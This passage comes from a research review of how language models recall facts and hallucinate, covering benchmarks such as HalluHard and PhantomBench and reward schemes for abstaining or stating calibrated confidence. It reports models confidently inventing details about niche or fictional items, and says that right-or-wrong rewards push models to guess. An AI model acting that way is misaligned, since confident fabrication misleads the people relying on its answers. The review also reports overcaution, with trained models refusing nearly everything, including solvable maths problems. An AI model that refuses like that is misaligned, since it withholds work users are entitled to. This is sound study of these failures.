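| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7 | 55.4 | 56.9 |

Meaningless filler text produced most of the improvement in single answers. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can calculate before the first word of an answer. Each extra token also passes through those layers, and later tokens can use the results. Thinking mode alone does not explain the gain, because the model did worse when it received the filler sentence only once.

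For example, the researchers asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, Gemini answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, but in its chain of thought it had only restated the question and planned a web search it could not carry out. It also answered 2018 after filler text of similar length, but not after a single "Let me think."

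On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to 2,048 tokens and then declined, which fits Zhao's finding that longer thinking soon stops helping. Filler also did clearly worse than real thinking when the model had many attempts, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

Chains of thought about simple questions often list related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that repeated the question or identified the answer. They switched thinking off and gave the model the remaining facts with the question. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts, and a meaningless list of the same length did considerably worse. The real list still had an advantage after they removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all.

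They call this effect factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini named Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right name, Birendra. Given a list of related facts that left out the tenth king, it answered Birendra even with thinking off. Given a filler list instead, it named the seventh king.

Priming resembles the encoding test in WikiProfile, where a model given text from the original article produces a fact that it doesn't produce when given only a question. A model that lists nine kings is, in effect, writing some of that surrounding text itself.

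### False facts on the way to an answer

A model can also prime itself with facts that are wrong. To measure this risk, Gekhman and colleagues took 100 chains of thought for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model that wrote them, check every extracted fact with web search. They set aside chains that contained no facts or facts that the checker could not settle. The table gives the percentage of the remaining chains that ended in a correct answer:

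| | No false facts | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

Most reasoning chains on SimpleQA-Verified did not reach the right answer, even when they contained no false intermediate facts. A model may remember several true things about a scientist and still get the year of an award wrong.

The gaps in the table also exaggerate the effect of false facts, because hard questions tend to produce both false intermediate facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains that contained false facts and at least ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of chains without them and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if false facts made no difference and the rates were exact. It was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified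 and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

These slopes are weaker evidence than they appear. Some of the rates come from only ten chains, so they are very noisy, and noise in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

Another result from the study avoids this problem. Picking at random among the chains that contained facts gave 30.2% correct answers on SimpleQA-Verified, counting every question equally. Picking only among chains whose facts were all true raised this to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the figure rose from 58.4% to 59.8%. The first group includes the error-free chains, so the comparison understates the difference between chains with and without false facts, but the effect within a question is evidently much smaller than 15 or 39 points.

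The audit also doesn't show that a false fact in a chain causes the wrong answer. A chain may contain both because the model's memory of the whole subject is poor. To test for a cause, researchers could insert a false fact into an otherwise sound chain and see whether the answer changes.

### Training a model to recall

If models recall less than they store, training might help. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to TriviaQA questions. They then tested it on other questions without search:

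| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The gain was large on questions like those used in training but close to zero on SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts. We would expect this if a model with 20 billion parameters had never stored most of the SimpleQA answers. The chains of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and Ma and Hewitt saw no improvement in the reasoning. Often the trained model just stated the right answer earlier.

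Some of the improvement could have come from learning new facts during training. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) addresses this with a model trained only on rare facts, involving different types of relationship from those in the test. After training, the model could also produce common facts that it previously could not. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning can improve access to facts a model has already learned.

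Other training can make stored facts harder to recall. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a specialised subject reduced one model's TriviaQA score from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so the comparison alone can't show that the trivia the model stopped recalling was still in its weights.

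Ma and Hewitt's reward also scored an abstention no higher than a wrong answer. A model trained this way may recall more but still guess whenever recall fails. Ma and Hewitt did not report how often it abstained.

### Can a model tell a hard fact from a missing one?

What a model can recall depends on how much it thinks. A model that can't immediately name the tenth king of Nepal may be able to after listing the other nine, but only if it stored the name in training. The model may be unable to distinguish a name it could still recall from one it never stored, because in both cases it has no ready answer but can recall related facts and produce plausible candidates. It would then have no good basis for deciding whether to keep thinking or abstain.

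Neither of the 2026 studies tested this inference directly. If it is wrong, models should respond differently when an answer is within reach than when it is not. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Knowing Without Naming*, using words instead of facts. They gave six open models a definition and asked for the word. If a model did not produce the word in 21 attempts, they checked whether it could pick it from four options.

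When asked for the word for a country's belief in managing its foreign relations alone, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. It recognised the correct word, "unilateralism", every time it appeared among the options, and produced it in all 20 attempts when given the first letter. Across all the English failures, the success rate was 62% with the right first letter, 11% with another try and no hint, and 5% with a wrong first letter.

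After a failure, the researchers let the model answer either that the word was on the tip of its tongue or that it did not know it. If these answers were informative, "tip of the tongue" should have been more common for words the model could recognise. The odds ratio was 1.06 (uncertainty range 0.75 to 1.50), where 1 means no relationship. Qwen, for instance, answered that it did not know "unilateralism". How often a model gave the "tip of the tongue" answer depended mainly on which company made it.

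Signals calculated from the models did somewhat better. Semantic entropy, P(True) and probes all helped separate failures from successes, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.84. But with one partial exception in English, they did not separate failures on recognisable words from other failures. Each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words, so the study could have missed a weak signal.

These results support the inference, but recognition is an imperfect measure of what a model has stored. A model can pass a multiple-choice test by elimination, and the models also produced some words they had failed to recognise when given the first letter. Facts may also behave differently from vocabulary. When Xia and colleagues repeated the first-letter test on 300 items that were not vocabulary, including arithmetic, it worked on only 2% of them.

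Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, had more success with factual questions. Giving 16 open models the first token of the right answer corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a token often contains several letters and these models had failed each question only once, not 21 times.

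A first token can also give the answer away. Someone who knows only that an Olympic host city starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four of the models either the start of the right answer or an equally likely start of a wrong answer of the same type, such as "London". The models continued the right start with more confidence in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This means they had some information about which answer was right, but they usually continued their original wrong start with more confidence than the right one.

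Examining a model's internal activity may not reliably reveal wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. When a wrong answer draws on real associations with the subject, the internal activity is much like that for a correct answer. In these cases, detectors had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69 on Llama models.

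*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models store facts partly separately for different kinds of task. If so, a model can have a fact stored for completing an article but not for answering a question, so whether a fact counts as "stored" depends on the task.

The models that Xia and Sok tested were not trained to reason at length. Yoon and, separately, Podolak and Verma found that confidence becomes more informative once a model has considered several alternatives. However, they measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It could do that well and still not show whether a wrong answer calls for more thought or an admission of ignorance.

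## 2026: why thinly covered facts are more dangerous than invented ones

If a model can't distinguish a fact it could still recall from one it never stored, niche facts should be especially hard for it, because it has often learned something about the subject but perhaps not the detail someone asks for. In 2026, researchers compared how models handle niche facts and fabricated items. Leading models seem more likely to guess about niche facts, although the studies differ on how similar the two cases are.

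### Conversations that require sources

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to resemble ordinary use more closely than a list of short questions does. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One asks how survival analysis, a statistical method, handles incomplete observations. Another asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

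Outside programming, the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A checking program splits the answers into single claims, searches the web up to five times for each, and can read whole documents, including PDFs. A claim passes only if the cited source exists as described and supports what the model wrote. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and correctly cited the paper that introduced the test. That paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim counted as a hallucination.

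The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail the check, except in programming, where it is the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations in each of the other fields and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per field for each model.

Two postgraduate students also checked more than 120 claims by hand. The program agreed with the students on whether the source was real for 97% of claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. The students agreed with each other about 93% of the time on both questions.

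These are some of the hallucination rates, in per cent:

| | Average | Legal cases | Medical | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 58.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking and web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
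| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.8 | 56.4 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 74.6 |

A rate of 60% may overstate the share of false claims, because a claim also fails if the source supports only part of it, if the citation gives the wrong year, or if the model attributes a true statement to the wrong paper. Without search, the model has to recall both a fact and a document that contains it, which is harder than recalling the fact alone.

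Web search lowered the average hallucination rate by about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 30 for Claude Opus 4.5. HalluHard's project website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2, whose average was 38.2%.

Search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them describe those sources correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the share that the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. For Claude, these shares fell from 39% to 7% and from 84% to 30%. Claude's lead may come partly from citing sources it could read. The models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude more often cited encyclopedic pages. With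 search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

Even without search, models got the content of a source wrong much more often than its title or authors. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. A model can therefore give a paper's title correctly but have almost no information for describing its results.

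The programming results fit the same idea. GPT-5 without thinking hallucinated in 29% of responses about Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, but in 62% about Elixir and 63% about Scala. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller gap, hallucinating in 20% of responses about Python and 29% about Scala. The languages also differ in other ways, so coverage is only one possible explanation.

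Outside programming, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while Claude repeated only 4%. Such small shares suggest that something else contributed, perhaps that follow-up questions ask for more specific details, which are less likely to be in a model's memory. In programming, the rates fell in later turns, as the conversations narrowed to fixing a particular piece of code.

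### More effort without steady improvement

Fan and colleagues tested several levels of thinking effort on the legal questions:

| | Effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 734 |
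| Claude Opus 4.5 | medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 1,073 |

Some thinking lowered GPT-5.2's rate a great deal, but the rate rose at medium effort before falling again. With this many claims, chance alone could move each figure by two points or more, so the order of the three thinking levels is uncertain. More effort barely changed Claude's rate.

Higher effort led Claude to make more claims. About 547 of the claims the program checked were hallucinations at low effort, and about 651 were at high effort, although the rate fell slightly. The true increase may be larger, because the program checked at most five claims per answer. Even if the rate stays constant, a user who reads the whole response will encounter more errors in a longer answer.

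The effect of thinking also depended on the field and the model. Thinking lowered GPT-5.2's rate by 13 points on legal cases but raised it by about one point on medical guidelines, and it made no overall difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues had found broadly the same pattern with short factual questions, where a little thinking often helped but further thinking seldom did.

### Real paintings and imaginary ones

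High error rates in long conversations could mean that models invent things freely or that they mostly get hard-to-remember details wrong. To find out which, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Art and research papers each had 50 questions about niche items and 50 about fabricated ones. Geography, history and science each had 50 questions about things that were either fabricated or extremely obscure.

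The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists who exhibit in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. The researchers used the same question templates for real and invented items so that a model couldn't tell them apart by the form of the question.

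In both art and research, models abstained more often on the fabricated items and struggled more with the niche ones. The direct comparison covers only 200 questions in two fields, but the researchers describe the gap as pronounced.

HalluHard proposes that niche items have usually left some traces in the training data, while fabricated items have left no consistent ones. These traces make a question seem answerable without supplying the answer. HalluHard's website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which models fill in missing specifics with the most likely details. A guess about a niche item also has some chance of being right, so training that rewards only right answers would encourage guessing. Part of the mechanism could be the features for familiar names that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer even when it lacked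 the requested fact.

Fan and colleagues cite earlier support from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues that included mixed and completely fabricated names. It found that models have enough information to identify things that don't exist. This supports the part of the hypothesis about fabricated items, but it doesn't show that traces of a real item cause a model to guess.

HalluHard doesn't show that either, because it did not measure how much each model had learned about each item. A stronger test would be to train several copies of a model, varying how often the training text mentions an item, from never to often. If the hypothesis is right, wrong answers should be most common between the two extremes.

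GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it could think, especially on niche items, but DeepSeek's models abstained less. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking helps a model detect the limits of its knowledge. Differences in what the developers rewarded during training could also explain the contrast.

### Sixty thousand things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen reached a seemingly different conclusion with PhantomBench, arguing that models treat fictional names much as they treat rare real ones. They made 62,411 fictional names, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places.

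They built the names automatically from parts of real ones. For example, they joined pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with it to get "entermolecule chemistry". For events, they attached a distinctive word or phrase to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for all 109,573 names in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 31,001 that appeared there.

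A name missing from Dolma could still be real. A web search check of 2,260 of the remaining names flagged 104 (4.6%) as real. Leaving those names out changed the results very little.

They asked about each name in several ways. Some questions asked whether it was real, while others took that for granted and asked for its meaning, date or place. Any answer that treated the name as real counted as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rate on 1,060 invented terms, as a percentage of responses:

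| | Is it real? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4 | 55 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6 | 42 | 14 | 27 |

When asked directly whether the terms were real, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6%, but it defined 42%. Models evidently often have enough information to doubt a term but still define it when the question assumes it exists. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" had happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name.

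The larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on every question except whether the term was real. At medium effort, gpt-oss-20b's rate on meanings fell from 55% to 41%, but this improvement may depend on which questions it finished. The model often reached its length limit before answering, and it completed 80% of its responses about meaning and only 25% of those about place.

Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions, and 11 of them still contained false information about related subjects.

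### Similar behaviour, different rates

To compare fictional names with real ones, Jung and Gonen chose rare names that occurred no more than 15 times in Dolma and common names that occurred at least 500 times. They measured how often eight models abstained on each group across four question types, treating terms and events separately. This gave 64 pairs of rates. Abstention rates on fictional names correlated at 0.78 with those on rare names and at 0.31 with those on common names.

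A correlation shows that two rates rise and fall together. It doesn't show that they are equal, as this example of three imaginary models makes clear:

| | Abstains on fabricated items | Abstains on niche items |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% |
| Model B | 70% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% |

The correlation here is 1.0, yet every model abstains 30 points less often on niche items than on invented ones. Fan's result is about this gap and Jung and Gonen's is about the correlation, so both can be right.

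Jung and Gonen also compared how models abstained. A model might express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant something else, ask for context, guess from the parts of the name, or decline to give a detail while treating the thing as real. They measured the difference between two groups of names with the total variation distance,

distance = ½ Σ |*p*(*k*) − *q*(*k*)|

where *p*(*k*) and *q*(*k*) are the shares of abstentions of type *k* in the two groups. A distance of 0.09 means that moving 9% of one group's abstentions to other types would make the two groups match. That was the median distance between fictional and rare names. The median distance from common names was about 0.43 for the fictional ones and 0.42 for the rare ones.

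One of the eight models, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so the counts describe its actual training data. Its distance between fictional and rare names was only 0.05. This is some evidence that a few traces don't change a model's behaviour, at least in a model of that size. But the distance compares kinds of abstention, not how often they occur, so the model could still have abstained less often on one group.

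The choice of models probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Seven of the eight models in this comparison have between 7 and 12 billion parameters, whereas HalluHard mostly tested leading commercial models. Calderon and colleagues found that small models fail to store many facts that larger ones encode. A small model may store nothing about a term that occurs ten times in billions of documents, so the term would be no different from an invented one. HalluHard's niche items may also have been less rare. A paper with 40 citations should appear in at least 40 reference lists, as well as in indexes and on its authors' pages.

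The form of the questions may also have made it easier for models to abstain on HalluHard's fabricated items than on many of PhantomBench's. HalluHard asks for exact details, such as authors, dimensions and document numbers, which a model can't work out from a name. PhantomBench also asks what a term means, and a model can build a plausible answer from the words in the term, whether or not anyone has ever used that term.

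Some of HalluHard's fabricated items may sound invented. "Mount Everbriar" could come from a fantasy novel, although the paper on thermoelastic metamaterials sounds real. Two people rated samples of PhantomBench's names, and their ratings showed no significant difference in plausibility between fictional and rare ones, but they judged the fictional events less specific. Fictional names to which a language model assigned higher probability drew more hallucinations. The rank correlation was only 0.19, so more convincing names might narrow Fan's gap but probably wouldn't close it.

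Finally, the studies scored different things. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on real names without checking whether the answers were right, so their comparison can't show which group is more dangerous. Fan and colleagues recorded hallucinations as well as abstentions. Suppose a model abstains on 90 of 100 questions about fabricated items and on 50 of 100 about niche ones. It hallucinates 10 times on the fabricated items. If 20 of its 50 niche answers are right, it hallucinates 30 times on the niche items, but if 45 are right, it does so only five times. The abstention rates are the same in both cases.

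### Three kinds of missing knowledge in one test

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, August 2026) tests 14 models, including Claude 5 Sonnet, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4, on niche facts, fabricated items and events after the training cutoff. The test has 750 questions of each kind, and another 750 that ask for a value missing from a supplied document. The models could not search, and the study excluded any response for which the provider reported thinking, so the results don't cover reasoning.

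A model's score combines three parts:

score = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of questions on which the model abstains or qualifies its answer. Avoidance is the share on which it doesn't give an unqualified wrong answer. Calibration is one minus the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated only for unqualified answers.

Questions about niche facts had the lowest average score of the four kinds, at 0.395, and questions about missing values in documents had the highest, at 0.679. Scores on fabricated items varied most between models, from 0.106 to 0.932, so the result of testing fabricated items on a single model could depend heavily on which model was chosen.

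The low score on niche facts is less bad than it looks, because the formula gives more points for abstaining than for a right answer. In the first two parts, an abstention earns 0.75 points, an unqualified right answer 0.45 and an unqualified wrong one nothing. Models gave unqualified right answers to 23.6% of the niche questions. Abstaining on those instead would have raised the first two parts of the score by about 0.07. That is much less than the difference in score between niche facts and missing document values, but it could be a large part of the difference between niche facts and fabricated items.

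Across the 14 models, scores on niche and fabricated questions had a correlation of 0.91. Scores were also lower on the niche questions, and together these findings would reconcile HalluHard with PhantomBench. Scores on questions about values missing from a document had almost no correlation with the others. Noticing a gap in a text may be a different skill from noticing one in memory, although 14 models are too few to be sure.

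The automatic scoring also understated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average, judging by 560 responses that two people classified by hand. The ranking of the models was broadly similar under their labels, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

### Where the training data runs out

A model's knowledge probably starts to fade before its training cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. News reports come first, followed by encyclopedia articles, books and passing mentions in texts on other subjects.

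Suppose 10,000 documents will eventually mention an election, but only 500 of them appear in the first month. If a model's training data ends one month after the vote, it can include at most those 500, so even a major event is thinly covered. The president who lost may appear in hundreds of thousands of older documents. When asked who the president is, the model may therefore confidently name the one who lost, even though its training data included news of the defeat.

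A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it answers reliably, is likely to be earlier than its stated cutoff and to vary by subject. Hundreds of newspapers report a football final within a day, but a scientific paper may not be cited for a year. Text collected from the web in a given month also includes many pages written years earlier, so recent events make up only a small part of it.

Even the stated cutoff can be vague. Among the models in HalluHard, OpenAI's have an exact cutoff date and Google's have only a cutoff month, while Fan and colleagues list the cutoffs of DeepSeek's models and GLM-4.7 as unknown. They took their research questions from papers published no later than 2023, so that every model could have seen those papers. DeepSeek V4 also has no exact public cutoff, so Şenol and colleagues assumed it was no later than 31 January 2026.

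In the August 2026 test, models gave unqualified right answers to 4.8% of the questions about events after the cutoff, or about 36 of the 750 for an average model. That is impossible for questions about things that don't exist, so later events and fabricated items are not equivalent, even though scores on the two were very closely related, with a correlation of 0.95 across models.

Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that knows the teams in a league or the candidates in an election can name a likely winner and will sometimes be right. Post-training might also have included more recent text. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. When the model is guessing, a later event resembles a niche fact, because the model knows the setting and lacks only the outcome.

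Amayuelas and colleagues found that models fail to express doubt about events close to their cutoff, according to Şenol and colleagues. Questions about events after the cutoff sometimes contain a clue that questions about niche facts lack. If someone asks about an election in October 2026, a model that knows its training ended in January can infer that it hasn't seen the result. It can't make that inference about an election held two weeks before the cutoff.

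## November 2025 to December 2026: rewarding models for admitting ignorance

A model will lack many niche facts and everything that happened after its training cutoff, however much text its developer collects. Since mid-2025, researchers have tried rewarding models for abstaining when they lack an answer or for stating their confidence honestly. These rewards can remove many wrong answers, but they often remove some right ones. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models hardly ever guessed on a leading test of factual knowledge, which raised the question of whether the loss of right answers is avoidable.

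### A reward for abstaining

Suppose training gives a model *r* points for a right answer, *a* for abstaining and *w* for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

*c* > (*a* − *w*) ÷ (*r* − *w*)

With the usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model gains by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

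The change affects GRPO, the training method that compares several responses to the same question. In the earlier example, a model gave three abstentions, four wrong guesses and one right guess, and the right-or-wrong reward discouraged abstentions as much as wrong guesses. With the three-way reward, the advantages are 1.98 for the right guess, 0.54 for each abstention and −0.90 for each wrong guess, so training makes abstaining more likely. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, abstaining would score below average and become less likely.

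Wei and colleagues trained two small models on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are average percentages of all questions when the models answered from memory:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
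| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

With the three-way reward, Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with the right-or-wrong reward. Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers must have been lucky guesses, but Qwen still missed about a third of the right answers it could have given.

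The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. In this test, on CRAG alone, Llama had retrieved documents to read:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions but only about one right answer. Raising it again removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. As the model became more cautious, it lost more right answers for each error it avoided.

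An older approach is to find the questions a model can't answer and fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. When Wei and colleagues did this with Llama, the model also abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems, even though it had got 83% right before the fine-tuning. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 3% and got 85% right. Fixed "I don't know" labels also become outdated as training changes what the model can answer. *KARL* (2026) addresses this by using answers sampled during training to estimate whether the model currently knows each fact.

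### Checking the facts in a chain of thought

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards abstaining more generously. A right answer earns 2 points, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer −1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 67% confident. The model gains a point for following the required format and loses one for not following it. It also earns up to one point for the share of facts in its chain of thought that an outside source supports. If three of four facts are supported and the format is correct, the model earns 2.75 points in total for abstaining and 0.75 for a wrong answer.

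They tested this on 300 SimpleQA questions with a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The number of right answers stayed the same, but there were only five. A model that abstained on everything would have scored better by most measures. The same model trained with TruthRL's reward answered 61.0% of the questions wrong, so checking the chain of thought apparently made little difference.

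*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reported an attempt to reproduce KnowRL and four other methods. The researchers could not fully reproduce any of the published results. KnowRL's training could collapse into constant refusals if they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the initial fine-tuning. They also applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the original model abstained on 81.2% and the KnowRL version on 82.2%, and both got about 3% right.

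Amatya and colleagues also tested the method that Meta researchers had reported reduced hallucination in long answers. They found no such improvement, and 36% of the trained model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the request. However, they used only a tenth as much training for this method as the Meta researchers had, and ran the training only once for each method. They did not test TruthRL, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts its results.

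### A reward for honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded both parts of such a response:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

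If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, *p*², by stating its confidence as exactly *p*. For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 if the model states 20% and −0.45 if it states 90%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some ways of grading confidence lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, would lose about 0.30 on average. The model could avoid the loss by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

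The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with supplied paragraphs, after removing some or all of the necessary text from two thirds of them. They also tested it on six other sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA:

| | Ordinary reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.37 | 0.03 |
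| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other sets: right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other sets: average gap | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other sets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy and became almost perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from chance to 0.69. Answers given with 60% confidence would be right about 60% of the time, but a rule to withhold low-confidence answers would still remove many right ones.

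### Comparing thinking with a direct answer

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different problem, that thinking can make a right answer wrong. Asked which country administers Christmas Island, a Qwen3 model correctly answered Australia without thinking. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Across TriviaQA, thinking corrected the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to 11.7% of questions and made its right answers wrong on 7.5%. Some of these changes are probably random, since a model can also change its answer when asked twice in the same way.

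The MARGO method has the model answer each training question six times with thinking and twice without, then compares all eight responses. A right answer earns 1 and anything else −1, apart from a tiny bonus for correct formatting. If both direct answers are right but only two of the six with thinking are, comparing those six only with one another would give each wrong answer an advantage of −0.71. Including the two direct answers raises the group's average reward and changes that advantage to −1.00, so training discourages the faulty reasoning more strongly.

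Average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions reached only 23.3% and 27.9%. The gain disappeared when the researchers chose training questions at random instead of choosing ones on which thinking made a clear difference.

MARGO therefore increased the number of right answers instead of reducing it. But its reward scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't encourage a model to abstain when it still can't recall a fact.

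### More facts or more awareness?

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues argued that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and have improved much less at recognising which facts they lack. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, most leading models answered nearly every question, and the cautious ones gave fewer right answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors. The researchers suspect that models may never be able to separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. If so, eliminating hallucinations would also mean losing some right answers, a loss they call a "utility tax".

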